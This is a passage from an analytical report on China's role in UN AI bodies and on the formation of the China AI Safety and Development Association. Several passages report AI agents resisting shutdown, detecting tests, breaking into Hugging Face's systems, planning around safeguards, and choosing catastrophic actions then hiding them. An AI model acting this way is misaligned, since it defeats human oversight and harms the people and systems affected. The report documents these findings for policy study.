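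In the meantime she wanted China, the United States and Europe to cooperate where they already agreed. She found some common ground in that autumn's American executive order on AI, since China and the United States were both turning to watermarks for AI-generated content and to assessments that companies must carry out in advance. She also argued that risks differ between languages. A developer of a Chinese chatbot has to screen for ambiguity, sarcasm and slang that an English-language system may mistranslate. This is a practical reason to involve Chinese experts in evaluation. Unlike Zeng at the Security Council, she criticised American export controls on chips, which she expected to speed up China's own research.

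Global Times also reported that Zhang felt "incredibly honored to represent China", although under her terms of service she represented nobody. The words are the newspaper's paraphrase, so she may have said something looser in Chinese. She may also have meant that she represented China in the way an athlete does. If she meant it literally, she misdescribed the post. The interview dates from November 2023, before the Advisory Body had published anything, so it is evidence of her outlook at that time but not of what she argued in the meetings.

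Zeng had already stated his views in his Council briefing before he began the work. In September 2024, the month of the final report, he showed a slide at the UN that named a Chinese AI safety network.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described its final report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point in it. Members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Zeng and Zhang therefore broadly agreed with the findings and recommendations, but this doesn't show that either of them proposed a particular recommendation or even liked it. Their membership also did not mean that their employers endorsed the report.

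Zeng went on to head Beijing-AISI, but that does not show that the idea of linking AI safety institutes was his. Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes a month before, and the 39 members included a British computer scientist, three Americans and an OpenAI executive, any of whom could have suggested it. Similarly, Beijing wants a central role for the UN and help for poorer countries, but so do most developing countries.

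Inferring Zeng's views from what the report omits is just as risky. None of its seven recommendations concerns nuclear weapons or an expert group for the Security Council, though Zeng made requests about both in 2023. Members wrote that they had spoken to people who feared extinction, that they did not know what the future would hold, and that they had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. Zeng may have argued for more and lost, or he may have thought these subjects better left to another forum. Only minutes, a signed dissent or his own account could settle the question.

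### From recommendation to resolution

Governments quickly committed to two of the seven recommendations. In September 2024, at a UN meeting called the Summit of the Future, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology. In it they committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI (United Nations) and to a global dialogue on AI governance (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026).

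The Advisory Body probably deserves a good part of the credit for the panel, though diplomats familiar with the IPCC could have had the same idea themselves. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. That is a little too simple, because governments had already been negotiating the Compact for months when the final report appeared. The interim report, which proposed assessments like the IPCC's, had a better chance of shaping the text.

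Governments took another year to agree on the details. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) noted in May 2025 that they were still negotiating the new panel's form and function. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

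The Assembly created bodies close to those the Advisory Body had proposed. The Scientific Panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, its members serve in a personal capacity, and a UN office supports it with help from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The Advisory Body wanted the Dialogue to meet twice a year, but the first meeting took place in July 2026 and the UN has scheduled the second for May 2027. The Assembly also limited the Scientific Panel to non-military uses of AI and told it to inform policy without prescribing any.

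### Forty seats and 117 votes

Guterres chose the members of the Advisory Body himself, but he proposed the members of the Scientific Panel and the General Assembly appointed them, which gave governments a say. He opened a public call for panel candidates in October 2025, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. There were more than 2,600 candidates. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* records that ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, and Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026.

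The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result of 12 February as 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The appointments run until 11 February 2029.

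Ukraine supported the Scientific Panel but objected to its Russian member, saying the member had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It publicly questioned whether an expert with such ties can serve in a personal capacity. UNRIC records no similar objection to the members from China. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

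Those two members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Fudan University describes Wang as the founder of Alibaba Cloud and director of ZJ Lab, a research centre in Hangzhou, and Song as president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, which is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, also connects Song with Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither man comes from the Institute of Automation or BAAI.

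Both of China's places on the Advisory Body went to scholars in Beijing, and both of its places on the Scientific Panel went to people who run institutes elsewhere. The UN did not necessarily turn Beijing's safety researchers down, since it is possible that neither Zeng nor anyone at BAAI applied. The odds were also poor, because no country has more than two members and Chinese applicants were in effect competing for two places. Wang, whose background is in cloud computing, does not share either outgoing member's field, brain-inspired AI or law.

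### The Scientific Panel's first findings

The Scientific Panel had less than five months to prepare for the first Dialogue and called its report preliminary. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel described a "broad consensus" in the report and repeated the Advisory Body's disclaimer almost word for word, including the phrase "not unilateral" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Song and Wang, like Zeng and Zhang, therefore broadly agreed with their panel's report but can't be quoted as the source of any one finding.

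Members warned above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. They found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which can make the results misleading. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Members called the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". Policymakers face what members called an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

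They also reported an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and noted that a few countries control key parts of the chip supply chain. These figures weaken the Advisory Body's argument against the nuclear comparison. AI in general is widespread, but the means to train the most powerful models, like the means to enrich uranium, are concentrated in a few places, and inspectors could in principle find them.

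Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also criticized the report's definition of AI because it describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. He fears that laws built on such wording will make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The definition does omit those people, but members discuss companies and human choices elsewhere in the report, and Salvaggio himself quotes the report's statement that most harm comes from decisions about design and deployment. The problem he describes would arise if a legislator copied only the definition.

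Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Such warnings were not new in Chinese state media, which had printed Zeng's warning about extinction three years earlier.

The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the report's release, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a preview from the UN's news service, describes two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society about how to regulate AI. A Beijing institute could take part without a seat on the Scientific Panel, but neither the Institute of Automation nor BAAI had an author on the report that was meant to be the discussion's scientific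 starting point.

In September the Scientific Panel addressed an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the panel's first thematic brief. In it, Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI, all of which had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

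Members offered two readings of the incident. The milder one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and better precautions would prevent a repeat. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In that case, stronger containment would not solve the problem, particularly once agents understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them. This second reading is closer to Zeng's long-term argument of 2023 than to his near-term one.

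The brief also raises the question of whether the Advisory Body's threshold for an agency, the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI systems, has been met. The Scientific Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents. On a plain reading of "prospect", that comes close to meeting the threshold. Yet the Scientific Panel, which monitors the risk, may not prescribe policy, and the Advisory Body, which set the threshold and could have recommended an agency, had a mandate of only a year. The decision rests with governments, which could not agree on the Scientific Panel's membership without a vote.

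### Zeng's other UN posts

Zeng's connections with the UN do not depend on either body. Zeng was in the WHO group on AI in health (2019) and the UNESCO group on AI ethics (2020), and BrainCog also lists a second UNESCO group, from 2022, on putting UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. The first UNESCO group helped to prepare that recommendation, according to the biography of another member, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Like Zeng, she later joined the Advisory Body.

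In 2020 Zeng also became a consulting expert to China's national commission for UNESCO, a government body, so he was advising both UNESCO and one of its member states in the same period.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which studies arms control and security, lists Zeng as a Non-Resident Senior Fellow, an outside researcher attached to the institute. His UNIDIR profile gives no starting year, but it mentions his membership of the Advisory Body, so UNIDIR must have written or updated it after October 2023. The profile includes military AI and arms control among his interests and names him as founding director of a Defense AI and Arms Control Network. Those subjects fall outside the Scientific Panel's mandate, so UNIDIR is a more natural place than the panel for the questions he raised at the Security Council.

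## How China's counterpart to AI safety institutes was formed

CnAISDA appeared at a side event in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, and much of the work to form it happened out of public view. Singer and colleagues reconstructed the process from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media articles and party documents. Dated, published texts document some of the steps, but the account of the others relies on unnamed interviewees.

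### From Bletchley to a panel in Beijing

Singer and colleagues trace Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic AI risk to the late 2010s. In May 2023, Zeng and other Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit introduced a new type of institution, the national AI safety institute. China sent a group of academics to the summit, led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, despite what DigiChina calls "fierce opposition" to Chinese participation. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety.

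CnAISDA's founders instead trace it to Chinese policy. At the Paris launch, Xue Lan said the association was there to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China's foreign ministry published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. But no country had a national AI safety institute then, so the idea of a counterpart must have come later. Xue's account helps the association within China, where a body that carries out Chinese policy is easier to defend than a copy of a British one.

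There was little sign of a Chinese institute at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Chinese representatives attended, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments, but China did not sign the governments' statement about building a network of institutes.

The first sign came a month later, at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and head of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, took part in a panel on AI safety. Several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a possible Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues, who report the exchange, do not name the panellists. The panellists' enthusiasm did not commit anyone to creating an institute, and BAAI's role was to host the discussion.

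In July, two senior scientists went further and publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* They were Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu. Yao was concerned more with the danger of AI than with diplomacy. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that month, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

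### What the Third Plenum asked for

Also in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, where the leadership sets out its economic and social programme for the next five years. The published decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", in Singer and colleagues' translation. Many observers read this as a hint that a Chinese safety institute was coming, according to AI Frontiers.

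The Central Committee's decision did not mention an institute or specify which risks the system should address. The phrase appears among major public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests that its drafters had large-scale dangers in mind, but the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The clearest link to frontier AI came in a *People's Daily* article by a senior official in Jiangsu Province, who called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. Because the article appeared in the party's newspaper, it suggests what one may say in public, but a provincial official's view is weak evidence of what the Central Committee meant.

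The plenum asked for supervision and regulation, but the British and American institutes had no regulatory powers. Some of the later follow-up went through emergency planning instead. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a revised National Emergency Response Plan released on 25 February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The plenum did not order what Yao and his allies went on to build, but it probably helped them by showing that the leadership took AI safety seriously.

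### Five names in four months

Between June and September 2024, at least five bodies, websites or projects appeared with names that could have led a foreigner to think each was China's AI safety institute.

| Name in English | First appearance | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Network | June 2024 | Yi Zeng announced it |
| Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | July 2024 | A research centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a municipal information-security testing centre, with support from two city agencies |
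| Beijing-AISI | September 2024 | Several Beijing bodies, with Zeng as head |
| China AI Development and Safety Research Network | September 2024 | Zeng showed the name on a slide at the United Nations; its sponsors are unknown |
| China AI Development and Safety Network | By September 2024 | An anonymous website |

Zeng described the first of these on social media as "complementary" to the safety institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* doubts that it was a real hub of activity, because its website was only in English and its homepage just linked to the listed members' existing work. The Shanghai laboratory had firmer official support. Its founders unveiled it at the close of WAIC and said it would study safety standards, develop technical tools for governance and serve the AI industry.

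Beijing-AISI chose an English abbreviation that echoes those of the British and American institutes as part of a bid to be seen as China's counterpart to them. Its Chinese name translates more directly as "Beijing AI Safety and Governance Laboratory". The bid had some success, since Britain's institute held a meeting there in October 2024. Elmgren and Guest describe the Beijing and Shanghai bodies as "not-so-subtly vying" for promotion to the national level.

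At the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide naming the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly analogous to a safety institute. The name is an exact translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA launched five months later. The anonymous website, which the Internet Archive first captured the same month as Zeng's presentation, also used that Chinese name. Either the national project was far enough along by then to have a name, or its founders later adopted one already in use.

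Either way, Zeng was close to the project, and Singer and colleagues list him among the notable figures involved in building it. But the slide doesn't show that a national body existed. DigiChina reports that in late October and early November, several Chinese and foreign AI policy experts in Beijing noted that nobody had yet announced one.

Other accounts of how the institute was formed are unconfirmed. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese stakeholders "seemed to be debating" what form it should take, who should lead it and who should belong. Outsiders could still predict the outcome fairly well. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identified five organisations as the most promising partners for foreign institutes. Four of them later joined CnAISDA, either directly or through a parent university: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance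 and CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The fifth, the standards committee TC260, did not join. A month after that paper, Elmgren and Guest suggested that China might combine existing bodies into a consortium, as it later did.

By then, a network was also an accepted form for such an institute. Canada had already spread the work across existing organisations, and France and India announced similar arrangements in January 2025. A network also appealed to China because it avoided having to pick a winner between Beijing and Shanghai.

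### San Francisco without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China's absence has at least four possible explanations, some of which fit the evidence better than others.

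The simplest explanation for China's absence is that it had no institute to send. DigiChina thinks this was at least part of the reason. But Elmgren and Guest point out that Kenya and Australia were invited even though neither had an institute that November. The mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", so a think tank under a Chinese ministry might have qualified if both sides had wanted it to.

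Nor can the missing Chinese signature in Seoul explain much. Kenya had not signed that statement either.

A third possibility is that the hosts did not want China as a member. Elmgren and Guest say that China "wasn't invited". Two months before the meeting, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was still working out "exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some sessions. The Americans thus seem to have treated Chinese scientists and the Chinese state differently.

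The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, reports that the Chinese delegation believed the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model testing within the West and so create de facto rules without China. The network's inclusion of Kenya and Singapore weakens this explanation, but the delegation was right about the effect. If ten governments agree on how to test a model, anyone outside the group can adopt their method or build a rival one, but has no say in it.

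The last explanation is that Beijing held back. Elmgren and Guest suggest that officials may have disliked following a trend set by Britain and the United States, and may have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute on a Western model that the Western group then refused to admit. Rivalry between Chinese bodies would have slowed things further. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders inferred them, and DigiChina describes similar theories as private speculation.

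The third and fourth explanations reinforce each other, since an institute is worth less to China if the United States is likely to exclude it. The lack of an invitation is the best-documented fact, and Kenya's presence makes it hard to attribute China's absence only to its lack of an institute. Why the Americans did not invite China remains unknown. They were willing to discuss AI risk and safety with Chinese officials, and had done so in May 2024.

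If CnAISDA's founders mainly wanted a seat in that network, they launched at a bad time. By February 2025 the Trump administration had taken office, the director of the American institute had resigned, and the network faced possible funding gaps. Paris was a friendlier place to launch. France and China had issued a joint statement on AI governance in 2024, which the launch's organisers cited as part of the background.

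### The launch in Paris

News of the association emerged gradually. By 6 February 2025 the association had a website with many dead links, and the official list of summit side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

On 10 February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, appeared with Yoshua Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute forum. Asked why China had not established a safety institute, she replied that it had set up an equivalent with government support, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She said China had chosen a network so that the many departments, institutions and companies already working on AI safety could all take part. Her answer described the Chinese scene fairly and the previous summer's contest diplomatically.

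The formal launch followed on 11 February. The association hosted it, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised it. The organisers reported more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000.

Xue Lan chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Yao said that international cooperation had a sound foundation and that Chinese safety research teams were expanding. Much of the rest of the event was about technology and its uses. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five levels of artificial general intelligence, the last being consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and third. Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory, described the use of AI in Chinese farming, business and health care. Shen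 Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that security should create room for innovation and not become an excuse to sacrifice development.

The foreign guests gave the sharpest warnings. Tegmark, whose remarks had prompted the Chinese panellists eight months earlier, argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass safety tests before deployment, as drugs and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depends mainly on the few countries that have the technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key.

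Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI among the organisations taking part, but names no speaker from either. Its account does not mention Zeng. Apart from Hu and a vice president of CAICT, the Chinese speakers it names all came from Tsinghua.

The claim that the association is equivalent to an AI safety institute has not been independently confirmed, since Xue and Fu made it and the summit's list of side events probably repeated what the organisers had submitted. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) described the association only as "semi-governmental". Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a far more senior official than China had sent to Bletchley, attended the Paris summit as Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development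 with other countries* (2025). Yet Concordia AI noted that spring that government representatives had not publicly endorsed the association, although state media covered the launch widely.

The timing was awkward for presenting an AI safety institute. That week, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese attendees noticed the wider shift towards development and innovation. The association's name includes both "safety" and "development", so it could suit either priority.

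### Six proposals, two versions

At the launch, the association presented an Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development. Singer and colleagues print it in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ in places.

The first of the initiative's six points gives the United Nations the central role in consultations on governance and calls for safety institutes to exchange views on common risks and share good practice. This combines China's usual preference for the UN with a forum outside it. The same point makes a strong demand, that the international community be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text refers to curbing their *distribution*. Many leading Chinese developers release their models openly for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released this way.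 Fu defended open models that same week, saying that they make flaws easier to find and fix. Both positions are defensible, but a government that took the demand seriously would sometimes have to stop an open release, and the initiative does not specify when.

The second point covers disinformation and misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. The English version adds "the manipulation of public opinion" to disinformation, but the Chinese version has no equivalent phrase.

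The third point, the most important for frontier AI, is that scientists and governments should reach a scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. A red line is something no developer should let a system do, such as copy itself onto other computers without permission. An early-warning threshold is a measurement that shows a system is getting close to a red line. Without thresholds, people may learn that a system has crossed a red line only after it has done damage. For example, testers could score how much a model helps a novice who is trying to make a biological weapon, and governments could agree on a score at which the developer has to pause and add safeguards, well before any model can provide complete instructions.

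The Chinese version mentions red lines and the same catastrophic and existential risks, but it asks only for early warning (*yujing*, 预警) about such systems and has no word for "thresholds". Early warning usually implies some trigger, so the English may just spell out what the Chinese leaves implicit. Still, a government can issue a warning in a speech, whereas a threshold requires an agreed test, a number and someone to run the test, none of which either version supplies.

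A Chinese institution could already talk about red lines safely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that Premier Li Qiang had called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024. Mentioning existential risk was bolder. When Zeng warned the Security Council of extinction in 2023, he spoke only for himself. A year and a half later, a body that claimed to represent China acknowledged the risk in writing, though it said only that certain systems "may" pose it.

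The remaining points are more routine. The fourth calls for research institutions, companies and governments to share information on safety standards and regulation. The fifth calls for international research networks and for expert panels to identify and assess AI risks around the world. In the Chinese text, the panels would also do testing. The sixth calls for leading countries to help others with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing, which resembles the capacity-building the UN's advisers had recommended the previous September.

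All six points are either calls for others to act or statements of what the association supports and encourages. None commits a member institution to test a model, publish a result or hold back a release. That is normal for a launch document, but it means the initiative is evidence of little more than what these institutions were willing to say in Paris.

### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

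CnAISDA's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English name, "China AI Safety and Development Association", puts safety before development, omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues suggest that the order of "safety" and "development" may be deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first at home. Fu's remarks in Paris are consistent with this. In Tsinghua's English account, she refers to the "Chinese AI Safety and Development Network", while Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) puts development first.

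If the word order in the association's English name is a strategy, though, the founders apply it carelessly. The Institute for AI International Governance headlined its English report of the launch "China AI Development and Safety Association" but reversed the order at the end of the same page. In March 2026 the institute's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* again put development first, though it described a visit by foreign safety researchers, the readers such a strategy would target. By that summer the institute was back to "Safety and Development". Uncoordinated translation explains this better than a message aimed at foreigners, at least after the first few weeks.

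Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen the word "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. "Network" is more accurate, because an association normally has officers and an office of its own, and Geopolitechs describes CnAISDA at its launch as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

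## How the association is built and what its two Beijing research institutes bring

CnAISDA consists of eight existing institutions, six in Beijing and two in Shanghai, that still run their own affairs. The membership seems stable, because Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight names in July 2026 that DigiChina had found on the association's website in February 2025.

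| Member | Type | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University, Beijing | The contact point and most of the well-known spokespeople |
| Peking University | University, Beijing | Technical research, including work on superalignment |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing | Yi Zeng, and research on brain-inspired AI, ethics and alignment |
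| BAAI | Government-backed research institute, Beijing | Model building, model testing and conferences |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute, Shanghai | Tests for severe risks from frontier AI |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Government-backed research institute, Shanghai | Research under Andrew Yao |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry, Beijing | Model testing, standards and policy advice |
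| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under the industry ministry, Beijing | Industry research and possibly administrative support |

CAICT was an obvious choice. It published a framework for AI security in 2018 and now runs its own safety assessments, inviting Chinese companies to register for the first batch of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

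Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it has little connection with AI. It provides research and technical services to the government and says it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues speculate that it might do similar support work for CnAISDA, or argue for industrial development in a group otherwise full of safety researchers. CCID also says it has an arm that works for the military industry, which could make some foreign governments wary of the association.

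Three members, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have done substantial work on safety evaluation. Some of their tests check for answers that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Others, such as tests of whether a model would tell a user how to make a dangerous chemical, resemble British or American ones. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge.

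The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published an unusually detailed example. In July 2025 it reported tests of 18 leading models for seven kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It used early-warning indicators and red lines, which the association's Paris initiative had called for but not defined. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the work, but Concordia AI co-wrote the underlying framework, so it is not a neutral judge. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, as AI Frontiers notes, so Chinese and British testers can share a tool without an agreement between their institutes.

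### An address at Tsinghua

The phone number and address on the association's website both belong to Tsinghua University. When the association launched, the website listed ten experts but no director. AI Frontiers identifies six of the people featured there: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, and Zeng. Fu Ying, who has spoken for the association more prominently than anyone else, also works at Tsinghua, but Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on the website.

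Tsinghua's influence extends beyond its own seat, because Yao leads both a Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

Xue, Zeng and Yao clearly have influence over the association, but nobody has shown that any of them runs it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists them as the association's "leadership" in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It cites Singer and colleagues, who call the three notable figures in building the association but don't assign any of them a post. MIRI also dates the founding to June 2025, which is when Singer and colleagues published their study.

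Some of the experts have studied the dangers that the Paris initiative described. Xu Wei was a senior author of *Nuclear Deployed*, a March 2025 paper by researchers from Tsinghua, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and elsewhere. The researchers put AI agents built on 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI, many of the models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better often behaved worse. The simulations don't show how often an agent would do this in real use, but they give at least one of the association's experts first-hand evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI.

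In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. AI Frontiers reported in October that the association still had no staff or budget of its own, and no Chinese-language website. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff.

It is less certain whether that remains true at the end of 2026. The website was still online in April 2026, when MIRI consulted it. The Tsinghua institute's July 2026 account of the association mentions no director, secretariat, staff or budget, but a news item about an event would be unlikely to discuss a budget. Better evidence is that three of the event's four co-hosts were Tsinghua bodies and that a Tsinghua institute published the account on its own site. The association still seems to rely on its members for staff, mostly on Tsinghua.

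The association borrows its staff from its eight members, which employ far more AI researchers than any government safety institute. Many institutes elsewhere would be glad to have these researchers. But the researchers have other jobs, and the association has no budget to pay a laboratory to put its own projects aside for a month and test a model.

### Which part of the government supports it

For five months, only people close to the association, such as Fu Ying, had said that the government supported it. Huo Fupeng, who directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), then spoke at a session that the association organised on the first day of WAIC in July 2025. He said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

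Huo called for international work on frontier safety research and standards, and praised the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability. His statement is good evidence that the association has the official backing its founders claim. It doesn't specify what the support consists of, which ministry gave it, or whether anyone in government has to consider the association's advice. Huo also runs a centre within the NDRC, not the commission itself.

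Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor a month before Huo spoke. His appearance and the commission's later work fit that suggestion. In March 2025 its annual report mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research for the first time, and in July 2026 it released an action plan that includes international collaboration on AI safety governance, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). This shows that the NDRC cares about AI safety, but not that it oversees the association.

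Two of the eight members, CAICT and CCID, belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither the NDRC nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has helped shape the country's AI rules, has a body among the eight. The industry ministry may have supplied members and the NDRC political support, but no official has said so.

Which part of the government supports CnAISDA matters in practice because the ministries do different things. The NDRC plans the economy and could fund a testing centre. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, so a warning about a dangerous chatbot would have more effect there. A foreign institute that knows only that "the government" supports CnAISDA can't tell which of the two, if either, would see its warning.

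### What BAAI brings

BAAI builds large models, tests them and regularly hosts foreign researchers, a combination few other members share. Experience of building models helps testers understand where models tend to fail and how a developer might patch a symptom without removing the cause. It also creates a conflict of interest whenever BAAI compares its own models with those of other developers. An independent body could check those results, but the association has no testers of its own.

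BAAI's most useful foreign work for the association is with Singapore. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system do something harmful or forbidden. They might ask for dangerous instructions in slang or spread one forbidden request over ten innocent ones. The partnership makes sense because many Singaporeans speak Chinese and the country has an obvious interest in how models behave in more than one language.

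Singapore is a founding member of the International Network, which governments convened in San Francisco without China, yet it tested AI with a Chinese institute. Its partner was BAAI, not CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues mention the work only in passing, without saying which models the two sides attacked, when, or what they found. Their account is good evidence that such cooperation is possible, but it doesn't show how much the work achieved.

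The US added BAAI to its Entity List in March 2025, a month after the launch in Paris. The listing bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. According to AI Frontiers, non-commercial contact remains legal, but the listing is likely to discourage it because the boundary is unclear on technical subjects. An American researcher may discuss a test with BAAI, but would want a lawyer's advice before sending the software. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Chinese contacts at the conference most often asked for firms to be removed from such lists.

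Despite its experience, BAAI has little visible role in running the association. None of the six experts in AI Frontiers' account works there, although one of the other four might. The closest known link is Zeng, who founded the ethics centre at BAAI but is listed as a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On the public evidence, BAAI contributes its name and its capacity for testing, while people from Tsinghua do most of the speaking. BAAI may do more in private.

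### What the Institute of Automation brings

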